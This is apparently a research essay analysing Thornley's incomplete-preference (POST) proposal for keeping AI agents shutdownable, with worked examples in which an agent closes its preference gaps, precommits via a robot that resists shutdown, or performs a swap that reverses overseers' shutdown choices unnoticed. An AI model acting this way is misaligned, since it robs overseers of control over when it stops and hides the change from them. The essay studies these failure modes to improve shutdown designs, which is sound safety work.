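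Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent makes only harmless modifications, meaning that every policy it adopts is still optimal by its original utility function. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so a new policy that would act badly after even one of them has a lower expected utility, and the agent rejects it. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The result holds even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily, but it covers only the situations the agent actually encounters. A modification could still change what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

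The theorem assumes a utility function that assigns a number to every history, which rules out gaps. When the only choice is between a short life and a long one, a POST-agent could come to pick the long one every time without acting against its present preferences. Wanting to preserve its goals would therefore give it no reason to resist that change.

The agent has no special reason to remove its random choices either. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may remove its own tendency to explore, because trying actions at random usually lowers expected utility. But when a POST-agent chooses randomly between lengths, it never picks an option it likes less than another available one.

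### The argument from timestep dominance

Thornley replies that closing the gaps would probably use at least a little time, energy or computing power, and would bring no gain at any trajectory length. All the gaps are between trajectories of different lengths, so the agent would acquire preferences only between lengths, and these would not help it do better within any one length. Leaving the gaps alone therefore timestep-dominates closing them.

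Suppose the agent will make 5 paperclips if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late, and that rewriting its preferences would take as long as making one paperclip. Closing the gaps would leave it with 4 or 8. Suppose the change would also raise the chance of late shutdown from 10 to 90 per cent. The expected number of paperclips would then rise from 5.4 to 7.6. An agent that satisfies timestep dominance ignores that rise and keeps its gaps, because closing them would leave it with one paperclip fewer whenever shutdown came.

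An agent can use its present disposition to decide whether to keep that disposition without circularity. The realistic chess program does the same when it judges a new utility function by its old one. But the disposition has to govern choices about the agent's own preferences, and training may not include any such choices. Thornley proposes training on simple cases, in which the agent can spend resources to change when shutdown comes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Thornley's 2024 post that the disposition would have to generalise extremely far from training. Thornley replied that timestep dominance is simple and easy to reward accurately. That is some reason to expect it to generalise, but a choice about rewriting one's own parameters is very different from the training cases.

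The first premise is plausible for the systems Thornley has in mind. In 2025, Thornley wrote that artificial agents will probably find it difficult to modify their preferences and use up resources in doing so, and that people can increase both the difficulty and the resources required. Even a tiny loss of resources is enough for the argument if no gain offsets it. But an agent may close its gaps as a by-product of another change. Everitt and colleagues note that some self-modifications are useful, such as those that speed up computation. If an upgrade let the agent make more paperclips at every length and also happened to close its gaps, the gain could easily exceed the loss.

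### What if closing the gaps is free?

Thornley does not work through the case in which the agent can close its gaps without giving anything up, but his Allow and Resist example shows what can happen. Suppose the agent knows it will later choose between Allow and Resist, and that closing its gaps would make it care only about maximising the expected number of paperclips. It will choose Resist if it closes the gaps and Allow if it keeps them.

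| | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if shutdown comes late | Overall expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the gaps, then choose Allow | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Close the gaps, then choose Resist | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

Closing the gaps yields one fewer paperclip at each length by the present agent's standards, even though the modification used no resources, so keeping them is timestep-dominant. This also answers part of the original worry. The agent may have no preference between a short life and a long one, but it prefers Allow to Resist and can protect that preference like any other.

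The result does not depend on the completed agent simply counting paperclips. Suppose it values a short life with any number of paperclips as much as a long life with two more. It then scores Allow at 1 and Resist at 0, whenever shutdown comes, so it chooses Allow. But if the late payoffs rise to 11 paperclips for Allow and 10 for Resist, with the same probabilities, Allow is worth 1.8 on this scale and Resist 7.2. The completed agent then resists, although Allow still yields one more paperclip at each length. Adjusting the scale again could fix this case, but no single scale will give the right answer for every set of payoffs. A completed agent that preferred short lives would make the opposite mistake and give up paperclips to bring shutdown forward.

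The loss comes from weighing the lengths by their probabilities. If the agent still ignored those probabilities after closing its gaps, it would keep choosing Allow.

Whether the agent notices the loss in the table depends on how it evaluates its future. An agent that is realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense would foresee that it would choose Resist after closing its gaps, and would count this as a loss. An ignorant agent would assume that it would choose Allow either way, so it might close its gaps at random. If the act of closing them had a downside, even the ignorant agent would see that and decline. A hedonistic agent would have no reason to keep any of its present preferences, with or without gaps.

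The choice is a loss only by the present agent's preferences. The completed agent makes more paperclips on average, and its user might welcome that. Thorstad objects that POST-agents give up performance, and thinks agents often should prefer longer lives because they can use the extra time to do good. This gives designers a reason to doubt whether they want the gaps, but it doesn't give an agent that already has the gaps a reason to close them.

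It does suggest that closing the gaps would be hard to undo. If someone offered to restore the completed agent's gaps before it chose between Allow and Resist, it would refuse for the same reason the chess robot refuses to take up checkers. A single mistake could therefore last, and people might struggle to correct it because the agent would now have a reason to resist shutdown.

Suppose instead that the agent is certain it will never face a choice in which its completed self would act differently. If closing the gaps also sacrifices nothing, it makes no difference at any trajectory length. Neither closing the gaps nor leaving them open then dominates, and the two options score equally under Neutrality+. On Thornley's behavioural definition of preference, the agent would choose between them at random. That would be harmless if the agent's prediction were right, but if the prediction were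 wrong, the agent might have closed its gaps before facing a real choice about shutdown.

A competent agent is unlikely to be that certain. Suppose it usually makes one paperclip if shut down early and three if shut down late, but has a 1 per cent chance of facing the choice between Allow and Resist. Closing the gaps then slightly lowers the expected number of paperclips for both early and late shutdown, so keeping the gaps timestep-dominates closing them. But this example assumes that the agent makes the same number of paperclips at each length whether or not the choice arises, which will not always be true.

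### When closing the gaps changes the mix

The second premise fails if closing the gaps makes situations with more expected paperclips more likely, given a particular trajectory length. The expected number of paperclips given late shutdown is an average over the situations the agent might be in, Σ P(s | late) × v(s, late), where v(s, late) is the number of paperclips the agent expects to make in situation s if it is shut down late. A change in preferences may leave every v the same or lower but still raise the average, because it can change which situations tend to last until late shutdown.

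For example, suppose the agent will soon learn whether it has plenty of wire or only a little, and that each is equally likely. If shutdown comes early, it makes 1 paperclip however much wire it has. If shutdown comes late, it makes 10 with plenty of wire and 2 with a little. Early and late shutdown are equally likely unless the agent resists. Resisting raises the chance of late shutdown to 90 per cent and reduces its output by one paperclip, but only if shutdown comes late.

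An agent that keeps its gaps never resists shutdown, so it averages 6 paperclips when shutdown comes late. A completed agent that maximises the expected total resists when it has plenty of wire, because resisting is then worth 8.2 paperclips and allowing shutdown is worth 5.5. It allows shutdown when it has only a little wire. Most late shutdowns therefore happen when it has plenty of wire, which raises its average for late shutdown to 6.5. Its average for early shutdown is still 1.

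If closing the gaps takes no resources, it therefore timestep-dominates keeping them. The agent prefers to allow shutdown once it knows it has plenty of wire, but before it knows, it prefers to become an agent that will resist shutdown. This is also why Everitt and colleagues' proof does not apply to POST-agents. Their agent can reject any policy that does worse after one observation and no better after the others. A POST-agent can't always do so, because such a policy may still give it a better average for one trajectory length.

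Closing the gaps here works like a precommitment, and an agent might get the same benefit by binding its future self without changing its preferences. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes a similar swap, in which an agent causes some button presses and prevents others to get better outcomes when nobody presses the button.

If closing the gaps slightly reduces the number of paperclips the agent makes, timestep dominance no longer determines whether the agent should close them. Suppose closing them means 0.1 fewer paperclips whenever shutdown comes. The agent then expects 0.9 paperclips given early shutdown and 6.4 given late shutdown, compared with 1 and 6 if it keeps its gaps. Each option is better for one shutdown time, so neither dominates.

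The agent then needs another rule. Under Neutrality+, if paperclips count the same at both lengths, closing the gaps scores 7.3 and keeping them scores 7, so the agent closes them. It would keep them if closing them meant losing more than 0.25 paperclips at each length, because the total loss would exceed the gain of 0.5.

In 2024, Thornley was still looking for a rule to cover such cases. One candidate was to maximise expected total utility among the options that no other option timestep-dominates. An agent following that rule would count the higher probability of late shutdown as a benefit, so it would close its gaps whenever doing so meant giving up less than 0.5 paperclips. At 0.5, closing them would no longer bring a gain given late shutdown, so keeping them would again timestep-dominate closing them. Neutrality+ therefore makes the gaps more secure than that rule would in this example,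 but it doesn't guarantee that they will last.

Thornley's second premise is therefore too strong as he stated it in 2024. Preferences between different lengths can lead an agent to do better on average within one length. The problem could be common, because a completed agent will tend to resist shutdown when staying on is especially valuable, and resisting in those cases improves the mix. In 2025, Thornley accepted that a POST-agent might have reason to modify its preferences to resist shutdown in some situations. He replied mainly that doing so would be difficult and have drawbacks.

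He adds that such an agent would modify itself in whatever way used the fewest resources, which would probably be easy to see. Hiding the change would use extra resources, and if hiding it only made early shutdown less likely, the agent would see no benefit in it. People could then notice what it was doing and shut it down. This is a useful safeguard, but it works only if people recognise the change in time. If the agent could alter its preferences quickly and easily as part of a routine update, people might miss the change even though the agent had not hidden it.

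### Having no reason to close the gaps is not a reason to keep them

Even when closing the gaps would be a waste, the agent may not mind losing them. Suppose that closing them uses a few resources and that no future choice will depend on whether they are there. The agent prefers not to close them, but only to save those resources. If a software fault were about to close them, preventing this would also use resources and bring no gain at any trajectory length, so an agent following timestep dominance would let the fault close them.

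The agent has a positive reason to keep its gaps when it expects to make worse choices without them. Suppose again that it will certainly face the choice between Allow and Resist, and that a fault will close its gaps unless it spends half a paperclip on a repair. With the repair, it chooses Allow and gets 0.5 paperclips if shutdown comes early and 2.5 if it comes late. Without the repair, it chooses Resist and gets 0 if shutdown comes early and 2 if it comes late. The agent makes the repair because it gets more paperclips that way whether shutdown comes early or late. It would give up anything up to one paperclip in either case to keep its gaps.

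The same figures show what it would take to persuade the agent to give up its gaps. Self-Aware Systems mentions a few unusual cases in which a system would agree to change its goals. For example, a very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products. A POST-agent would not have to be poor to agree to a change. If offered slightly more than one paperclip at each length, it would close its gaps and then choose Resist. If it expected no choices that depended on the gaps, it would accept any offer that made up for the resources used to close them.

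In 2024, Thornley listed a related problem he had not yet examined. Other agents might be able to get POST-agents to do undesirable things while giving up very little. An agent that wanted a POST-agent to stay on could, for example, pay it to change its preferences. Refusing the money would leave the POST-agent worse off at every trajectory length, so timestep dominance would favour accepting it.

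Designers could try to deter the agent from closing the gaps by giving it a separate aversion to changing its preferences. But Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. An agent that protected all its preferences would protect the bad ones along with the gaps. Thornley's plan is for people to shut the agent down first and retrain it afterwards, so the aversion would also have to avoid giving the agent a new reason to resist shutdown.

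Without such an aversion, how strongly the agent tries to keep its gaps depends on what it expects to happen. It will defend them if it expects to make serious mistakes about shutdown without them, and may close them if doing so would improve the mix of situations at some length. If it expects neither, it has little reason to keep or close them, and even a slight tendency towards tidier preferences could lead it to close them.

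## Would reflection close the gaps even without a practical gain?

Reflection could lead an agent to tidy its preferences and close the gaps in them without any practical gain. People sometimes change what they want because the old preference looks mistaken, arbitrary or needlessly complicated, even when the change gets them nothing. In John Wentworth and David Lorell's example, by contrast, a committee gives up its vetoes to get better pizza.

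Timestep dominance gives only partial protection against this. If the agent foresees that reconsidering its preferences will lead it to choose Resist over Allow, it has a reason not to reconsider them. But it may not foresee the result, and it may have to examine its preferences anyway to work out what they imply in an unfamiliar situation. Whether it keeps the gaps then depends partly on whether it sees them as a flaw.

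### Gaps that rest on ignorance

Someone who can't choose between two careers may not know enough about them, and a month in each might be enough to decide. If every gap came from a lack of knowledge, a capable agent would lose its gaps as it learned more, without setting out to change itself.

Thornley accepts that some gaps depend on uncertainty but denies that all do. A person could know everything about the taste and ingredients of two very different ice creams and still have no preference between them, even after one improves slightly. He adds that designers can train an agent to satisfy POST in environments where it knows exactly which trajectory each choice leads to. The gaps it learns there can't be a response to uncertainty about the outcome.

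The ice-cream example is open to dispute. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *Consequences of comparability*, argue that all agents, including irrational ones, have complete preferences. In their view, to prefer tea to coffee is to like tea more than coffee, and Irish, Mandarin and Finnish naturally express preferences with this kind of comparison. They also hold that someone who likes each of two things to some degree must either like one more or like both equally. They think people who seem to have a gap are mistaking not knowing their preference for not having one. On this account, the person in the ice-cream shop knows all about the flavours but not which one they like more.

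It is harder to see what a POST-agent would discover about itself in this way. Thornley defines a gap by how the agent chooses, and Dorr and colleagues agree that an agent could choose that way. They doubt that "prefer" ever means just a disposition to choose, but they allow people to introduce technical terms that break their principle, and Thornley uses "preference" as a technical term. So the argument from Dorr and colleagues doesn't show that the trained behaviour is impossible or unstable.

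A preference could still be hidden in the network. Thornley notes that a neural network is deterministic, and that randomness enters only when an action is sampled from the probabilities it produces. He replies that a hidden preference matters for shutdown only if the agent would give something up to make one length of life more likely. Dorr and colleagues point out that dispositions come in degrees, so a behavioural account of preference might do better to rely on which option an agent is more disposed to choose. On that account, an agent that picked the long life 60 per cent of the time would prefer it. That would be harmless as long as the agent still refused to make sacrifices for a longer life.

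The agent's own theory of preference could matter more. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* considers a robot that learns what a person wants from the person's choices. A person who has to choose between options they can't compare may choose differently on different occasions. The paper proves that the person will then look imperfectly rational to the robot, and concludes that the robot must not assume that human preferences are complete. A POST-agent that assumed its own preferences were complete could mistake its random choices for errors and try to correct them.

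### How wide can a considered gap be?

Gaps in human preferences have limits, unlike the gaps that POST requires. In his 2025 paper, Thornley calls preferences with limited gaps locally incomplete, and gives his own between ice-cream flavours as an example. He calls a POST-agent's preferences globally incomplete. A reflective agent might accept a gap between two lives of roughly similar merit but reject one between a short life with a million paperclips and a long life with none.

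Thornley replies that gaps have no evident maximum size and that experiments could test whether they have one. These replies concern what is possible, and they leave open whether an agent would endorse such wide gaps after thinking about them. Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang, the philosophers he cites for everyday examples, give limited help. Raz argued that two options can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. In *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), Chang denied that things of value are ever incomparable and argued that there are more ways of comparing them than people suppose. She later named one of these ways "parity", in which two things are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal.

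Parity doesn't fit POST, and Chang's 2002 argument for parity shows why. Mozart is clearly a better artist than some very bad painter. Imagine a series of painters that starts with the bad one and ends with Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last. Chang thinks a small improvement can't make a painter incomparable with Mozart if the previous painter was comparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. The argument needs the bad painter as a starting point, and POST has no equivalent, because no short life is so bad that the agent prefers a long one.

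The case against incomparability also applies most strongly to wide gaps. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) argue that we need universal comparability to explain why certain everyday inferences are valid. They rely partly on the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. An agent that judged that the short life with a million paperclips was good and the long life with none was not would then have to judge the short life better. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) answer the arguments from this principle and defend the possibility that some things are incomparable in value.

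A POST-agent could accept the principle and still avoid the conclusion. Dorr and colleagues themselves point out that a $6 coffee can be expensive for a coffee while a $7 sandwich is not expensive for a sandwich. This doesn't make the coffee more expensive than the sandwich. In the same way, the agent could judge a life good or bad for its length. The principle would push it to close its gaps only if it judged lives of every length by one standard of goodness.

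At least one view in ethics has gaps as wide as these. Thornley compares POST to the philosopher Ralf Bader's same-number utilitarianism, on which one population can be better than another of the same size, but populations of different sizes are incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* offers a looser parallel. Its proposed solution to the shutdown problem uses lexical priority instead of preference gaps: no gain on the task, however large, can outweigh the shutdown instruction. The paper notes that many ethical theories contain such priorities. People can therefore arrive at both kinds of preference through careful thought, although each of these views is controversial and an agent might not find them persuasive.

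### A simpler agent without gaps

Another argument for completeness is that an agent without gaps may well be simpler. If a capable agent has gaps, we can usually construct an equally capable agent without them by ranking the options that the first agent can't compare. The new agent doesn't need a rule like Petersen's to stop it wasting opportunities when it has no preference.

An agent doesn't have a reason to become simpler just because a simpler agent is possible. If simpler preferences saved computing power, closing the gaps would bring a practical gain. If training favoured simple preferences, the gaps might never form, but reflection wouldn't be the cause. Simplicity would matter in the agent's own reasoning only if the agent disliked complicated preferences or treated simplicity as a sign that preferences are correct. Scientists treat simplicity as a sign that a theory is true, but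 it is unclear what would make a preference for paperclips true. An agent can be very good at making paperclips without caring whether its preferences are simple or correct. It might still learn to prefer general principles from human writing, much of which praises them.

It is also unclear whether POST is complicated. Thornley argues that any capable agent will track how long it stays in operation, so to follow POST it only has to check whether that length is the same in two outcomes. Greenblatt thinks POST and timestep dominance would be unnatural concepts for most AIs. He asked whether people selectively bred to follow such rules would still follow them in very different circumstances. Thornley answered that breeding selects genes that build brains, while AI training adjusts what the network has learned, so we can infer little about one from the other. That seems right, but it doesn't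 show that POST would be simple for a network to learn.

Wanting complete preferences would by itself do little harm to an agent that follows Neutrality+, because its preferences are already complete over the choices it faces in deployment. The danger is that the agent would start weighting lengths by their probabilities. An expected-utility maximiser scores an option by Σ p(l | X) u_l(X_l), where p(l | X) is the probability of length l given that option. Neutrality+ leaves out the probability, so its formula is shorter.

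But Neutrality+ also needs exchange rates between lengths, which designers set in training. For example, to make the agent act as though one length were half as likely as another, they would teach it to value an extra dollar at the first length as much as an extra 50 cents at the second. An agent that knew the real probabilities might find these rates arbitrary and consider it an obvious improvement to use the real probabilities instead. If it made that change, it would have a reason to resist shutdown.

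### Caring about every obstacle except shutdown

A commenter on Thornley's 2024 post argued that it is irrational for an agent to care about every obstacle to its goals except being shut down. On this view, designers would have to leave a gap in the agent's understanding of the world or in its motivation, and an agent capable of reflection might repair it. Thornley's example of a robot crossing a road illustrates the objection. The robot waits for traffic to clear because a collision would stop it working, but it won't go out of its way to avoid a shutdown signal that would also stop it.

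Thornley replied that an agent following timestep dominance can refine its beliefs about the world and reason about consequences like any other agent. His proposal has an advantage over proposals that give an agent a false belief, such as that shutdown is impossible. An agent with such a belief might discover that it is false, or distort its other beliefs to protect it. A POST-agent doesn't need a false belief that learning more could expose.

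The supposed hole in the agent's motivation is not a mistake by the agent's own standard. A POST-agent prefers more paperclips to fewer when comparing lives of the same length, so it counts the collision as a loss but not the shutdown signal. Ignoring shutdown would be a blunder if its real goal were to make as many paperclips as possible over its whole life, but it has no such goal.

How the agent understands what it has learned therefore matters. Thornley warns that an agent trained not to tamper with its shutdown button might treat this as an external constraint, as some people treat an instinctive fear of heights, and look for ways to overcome it. An agent could regard its gaps in the same way if it first learned to maximise paperclips and only later learned to ignore shutdown. Thornley proposes to train POST from the start of reinforcement learning, when the agent learns from rewards,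 so that it never acquires a preference for longer lives. Greenblatt objected that later training could still replace the early preferences with different ones, which the agent might then conceal.

The agent could also find a conflict within its own preferences. Suppose it can choose between two options:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 (probability 0.8) | 1 (probability 0.2) |
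| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 6 (probability 0.2) | 5 (probability 0.8) |

Under timestep dominance, the agent prefers X to Y. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether it gets the option it chose or a third option, Z, which gives late shutdown and one paperclip for certain. If the agent chooses before the toss, it prefers Y. Early shutdown yields one paperclip with either choice, but late shutdown yields about 2.8 paperclips on average with Y and 1.8 with X, because Y makes it more likely that a late shutdown comes with a good result. If the agent learned from the toss that it would get the option it chose rather than Z, it would prefer X again.

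This example, adapted from one of Thornley's, violates the independence axiom, which requires that adding the same chance of Z to both options not reverse the preference between them. Of all the complaints the agent could make about itself, this violation seems the hardest to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on a taste for simplicity or on a goal the agent lacks. Thornley's main reply, that self-modification is difficult and uses up resources, gives a reflective agent no reason to think its preferences are sound. If the agent resolved the conflict by maximising expected paperclips, it would value Y at 4.2 and X at 2, and would then give up a paperclip at one length to make late shutdown more likely. It could instead reject independence and keep its preferences as they are.

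### From heuristics to principles

Thornley expects reflection to support timestep dominance. An agent might begin with a rough heuristic of not giving anything up to change when shutdown comes. If it later replaced its heuristics with cleaner principles, he thinks timestep dominance would be the natural choice, since it usually leads to the same decisions. Timestep dominance also follows from POST and a principle that Petersen calls Comparability Class Dominance. Under this principle, an agent should prefer one lottery to another if the first is at least as good given each class of comparable outcomes and better given at least one. Thornley considers the principle a requirement for any capable agent.

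Greenblatt doubts that reflection would end there, because timestep dominance is extremely sensitive to very unlikely conditionals. To compare two options, the agent has to consider how each would turn out for every length of time it might run. That includes cases it would never meet in training, such as people leaving it running after seeing it do something egregious. Thornley replied that expected-utility maximisers must consider remote possibilities too, and that both kinds of agent can use approximations. But an expected-utility maximiser weights each outcome by its probability, so a one-in-a-million chance of ten paperclips adds almost nothing to its total, while under Neutrality+ those ten paperclips can count in full.

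Thornley's 2025 paper includes a case in which this matters. The case is the choice between Allow and Resist with one change. If the agent resists and is still running afterwards, it takes this as evidence that it is powerful, and so expects to make 10 paperclips instead of 2.

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 (probability 0.9) | 0 (probability 0.1) |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 (probability 0.1) | 10 (probability 0.9) |

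The heuristic favours Allow, since resisting uses resources. Timestep dominance favours neither option, because Resist is now better if shutdown comes late. If paperclips count equally at both lengths, Neutrality+ favours Resist by 10 to 4. In this case, refining the heuristic would make the agent harder to shut down. Thornley conceded to Greenblatt that timestep dominance keeps agents shutdownable only where the unlikely conditionals are favourable, and that it is unclear how often they will be favourable.

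He gives several reasons to expect little trouble in practice. Surviving after allowing shutdown would also be good news, because it would suggest that people are willing to let the agent pursue its goals. He expects this news to matter more than evidence of the agent's power, since agents will probably be less sure about people than about their own power. Surviving after a feeble attempt to resist would be even better evidence of power than surviving after a determined one. The agent would therefore prefer the feeble attempt, which in his example raises the chance of late shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001. The evidence will also matter less as the agent becomes surer of what it and its overseers can do. The point about feeble attempts is ingenious because it uses the agent's disregard for the odds as a safeguard, but it assumes that a feeble attempt will rarely succeed.

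Greenblatt considered a way to make the remote cases more predictable. People could commit to giving the agent a tiny chance of never being shut down and being free to do whatever it wanted. When the agent imagined surviving, it would then mostly be imagining that outcome. He rejected the idea because, if people could make such commitments and train an AI to care about them, there would be simpler ways to make AI safe.

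Thornley thinks designers can also guide how the agent generalises. If it seems to be learning some rule other than POST, they can add situations in which the two rules lead to different choices and reward the behaviour they want. They can't always do this for honesty, because they may not know whether an answer is true or merely matches what they believe. For POST, they only need to know the lengths of the trajectories on offer. The remote cases are harder to train on, because the agent's behaviour in them depends on why it thinks people left it running.

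## Can the agent gain by binding its future self in advance?

An agent could leave its preferences unchanged and still arrange for shutdown to fail later. It might build a machine that will guard the button if certain news arrives, or schedule a program it cannot cancel. These are conditional precommitments, in which the agent binds its future self, or a machine it controls, to act in a certain way if it learns a certain thing. Such a commitment could bring the agent the same gain as closing its gaps did in the example with the wire.

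### Wentworth's swap

In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth describes how an agent could keep the odds of shutdown the same while changing which situations end in shutdown. In outcomes A1 and A2, nobody presses the shutdown button, and in B1 someone does. The agent prefers A2 to A1 and has a preference gap between B1 and each of the other two. It commits in advance to causing a button press wherever it would have got A1, so that it gets B1 instead, and to preventing the press wherever it would have got B1, so that it gets A2.

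Suppose there is a 50% chance that people will press the button. They will press it if they see that the agent has found a productive but harmful way to make paperclips, so preventing the press lets the agent make more paperclips than usual.

| | No swap | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| People would leave the button alone (probability 0.5) | A1: long life, 2 paperclips | B1: short life, 1 paperclip |
| People would press the button (probability 0.5) | B1: short life, 1 paperclip | A2: long life, 6 paperclips |

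The chance of a short life is one half with or without the swap. In a short life, the agent makes one paperclip either way. In a long life, it makes six with the swap and two without. If the swap uses no resources, it timestep-dominates doing nothing, so an agent that follows timestep dominance will prefer it.

A commenter on the post asked why this would matter if the odds of a button press stayed the same. One answer in the discussion was that people want to choose when the agent shuts down, and the swap takes that choice away from them. In this example, it reverses their choice every time, so the agent shuts down when they would have let it run and keeps running when they want it off. Someone who checked only how often the agent shut down would not notice the swap.

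Thornley's reply about trammelling is that repeated choice cannot reverse a preference the agent already has. This doesn't help against a free swap, because the agent's existing preferences favour the swap. Thornley has to rely on his other claim, that interfering with shutdown uses resources. A commenter on Wentworth's post illustrated this with lotteries. The agent would like to raise its chance of a good long life from 10 to 40 per cent and cut its chance of a poor one from 40 to 10 per cent, leaving a 50 per cent chance of B. If interfering uses resources, the agent gets a slightly worse version of B, so the new lottery is no longer better at every length.

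The commenter added that this only makes the swap optional. If the swap uses up half a paperclip in every case, the agent makes 0.5 paperclips instead of 1 in a short life and 5.5 instead of 2 in a long one, so neither option dominates. Under Neutrality+, with paperclips counting equally at both lengths, the swap scores 6 and doing nothing scores 3, so the agent makes the swap.

The same commenter doubted that a trained agent would turn down a huge gain in one kind of outcome to avoid a tiny loss in the other. A person who seems to have a gap between A and B would surely accept an even chance of each if someone added a billion dollars to A and took one dollar from B. An agent that follows Neutrality+ would also accept, for the same reason it invests.

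Suppose an agent can choose A or B, and choosing B will bring an offer to swap B for A+, which is better than A. An agent that takes A because it has no preference between A and B misses the chance of A+. A commenter on Petersen's article argued that a far-sighted agent would notice that it was missing such "bridges" to better options and modify itself to use them. Petersen replied that his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, lets the agent end up with either A+ or B, so the agent has no reason to make either more likely. The commenter pointed out that the rule still excludes A, so the agent has to choose B first.

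Petersen's reply removes the reason for self-modification, because an agent that follows his rule already uses the bridge. But the reply doesn't show that the agent will leave the button alone. If reaching B means causing or preventing a button press, the agent will do that unless the resources involved make the route unattractive. Wentworth suggested next working through a case where the agent could precommit, and Thornley's 2025 paper contains one.

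### A robot that acts on good news

Thornley calls the problem "managing the news", after a discussion in the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues. The agent arranges in advance to resist shutdown if it receives good news, or to seek shutdown if it receives bad news.

In Thornley's example, a money-making agent earns $1 at each of its first two timesteps and sees the result of a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent earns nothing at timestep 3 and shuts down at timestep 4. If it lands tails, the agent will probably shut down at timestep 3, but otherwise it earns another $3 and shuts down at timestep 4. Tails is the good news because it brings a chance of the $3. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands tails. Thornley writes "heads" in places, but his probabilities fit only tails.

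| Outcome | Total earned | Probability without the robot | Probability with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, shutdown at timestep 4 | $2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tails, shutdown at timestep 3 | $2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Tails, shutdown at timestep 4 | $5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If shutdown comes at timestep 3, the agent has earned $2 with or without the robot. If it comes at timestep 4, the agent's average earnings without the robot are (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) ÷ 0.6 = $2.50. With the robot, they are (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) ÷ 0.9, or about $3.33. Building a free robot therefore timestep-dominates not building one.

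As in the example with the wire, the agent gains because the share of late shutdowns that follow tails rises from one in six to four in nine. The robot doesn't increase what the agent earns in any row of the table. Thornley notes that an agent can gain this way even if it follows causal decision theory, which judges actions only by what they cause. The user would also expect to earn more, $3.20 instead of $2.30, but would lose control over when the agent shuts down.

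The agent would not do the robot's job itself. Suppose it has no robot, the coin has landed tails and one timestep has passed. If it allows shutdown, it will earn another $1 if shutdown comes early and $4 if it comes late. Resisting costs $1, reducing those amounts to nothing and $3, but raises the chance of late shutdown from 0.2 to 0.8. The agent allows shutdown, because it then earns $1 more whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley concludes that an agent can manage the news only if it can bind itself, or something it controls, to an action the agent will not want when the time comes.

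A plan alone would not be enough if the agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available one. Thornley's argument for shutdownability depends on that condition. But he answers the money pumps against incomplete preferences by saying that agents can make plans and keep to them. For both claims to hold, the agent must drop its plan if it would prefer to do something else, and otherwise keep to it. An agent that kept to its plans regardless could resist shutdown after tails without any robot.

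### How much would the agent pay for the robot?

In a version Thornley considers more realistic, the agent pays $1 at the first timestep to build the robot. The agent then earns an average of $1 if shutdown comes at timestep 3 and about $2.33 if it comes at timestep 4, compared with $2 and $2.50 without the robot. Thornley says that Neutrality+ rules out building the robot, but timestep dominance is enough to rule it out, because the agent is worse off with the robot whether shutdown comes at timestep 3 or 4.

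A dollar is a high price here, since the robot raises average earnings by only about $0.83 at the later timestep. Cheaper robots give different results:

| Price of the robot | Average if shutdown comes at timestep 3 | Average if shutdown comes at timestep 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | $2.00 | $2.50 | $4.50 |
| Free | $2.00 | $3.33 | $5.33 |
| $0.25 | $1.75 | $3.08 | $4.83 |
| $0.50 | $1.50 | $2.83 | $4.33 |
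| $1.00 | $1.00 | $2.33 | $3.33 |

If a dollar counts the same at both lengths, building a robot that costs c dollars scores 5.33 − 2c under Neutrality+, compared with 4.5 for not building one. The agent therefore builds the robot if it costs less than about $0.42. Between $0.42 and $0.83, Neutrality+ rules out building it, but timestep dominance rules out neither option. Above $0.83, timestep dominance also rules out building it.

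The $0.42 figure depends on the exchange rate between lengths. If a dollar in the longer life counts w times as much as a dollar in the shorter one, the agent will pay up to $0.83 × w ÷ (1 + w). Thornley wants designers to make the agent useful by having it act as though early shutdown were unlikely, so that it will invest for the future. This also raises the amount it will pay to bind itself. If it acts as though early shutdown had a 1 per cent probability, w is 99 and the agent will pay almost $0.83, nearly double the original figure.

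The amount the agent would pay for the robot also grows with the stakes. If the prize were $3,000 instead of $3, the robot would raise average earnings at the later timestep by about $833, and with equal weights the agent would pay up to about $417 for it. A bigger prize doesn't obviously make the robot harder to build. Because a precommitment can bring a real gain at one length, a loss deters the agent only if it is large enough to outweigh that gain. In the choice between Allow and Resist, even a tiny loss was enough, because resisting brought no gain at any length.

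### The independence axiom and the return of the money pump

Before the toss, the agent may want the robot to resist shutdown after tails, even though the agent will prefer to allow shutdown once it sees tails. These preferences violate the independence axiom, as did those in the earlier example with a third option Z. In symbols, the agent prefers X to Y but prefers pY + (1 − p)Z to pX + (1 − p)Z, where p is the probability that it gets the option it chose rather than Z.

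Suppose the robot is free to build but uses $0.50 of electricity if the coin lands tails. Let X be what follows tails without the robot, Y what follows tails with it, and Z what follows heads. The agent prefers X to Y, because X yields $2 or $5, depending on when shutdown comes, and Y yields $1.50 or $4.50. But before the toss, the agent prefers an even chance of Y or Z to an even chance of X or Z, because the first scores about 4.61 under Neutrality+ and the second scores 4.5.

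The reason lies in how a mixture is averaged. For a given length l, the average over a mixture of X and Z is:

[p × P(l | X) × u_l(X_l) + (1 − p) × P(l | Z) × u_l(Z_l)] ÷ [p × P(l | X) + (1 − p) × P(l | Z)]

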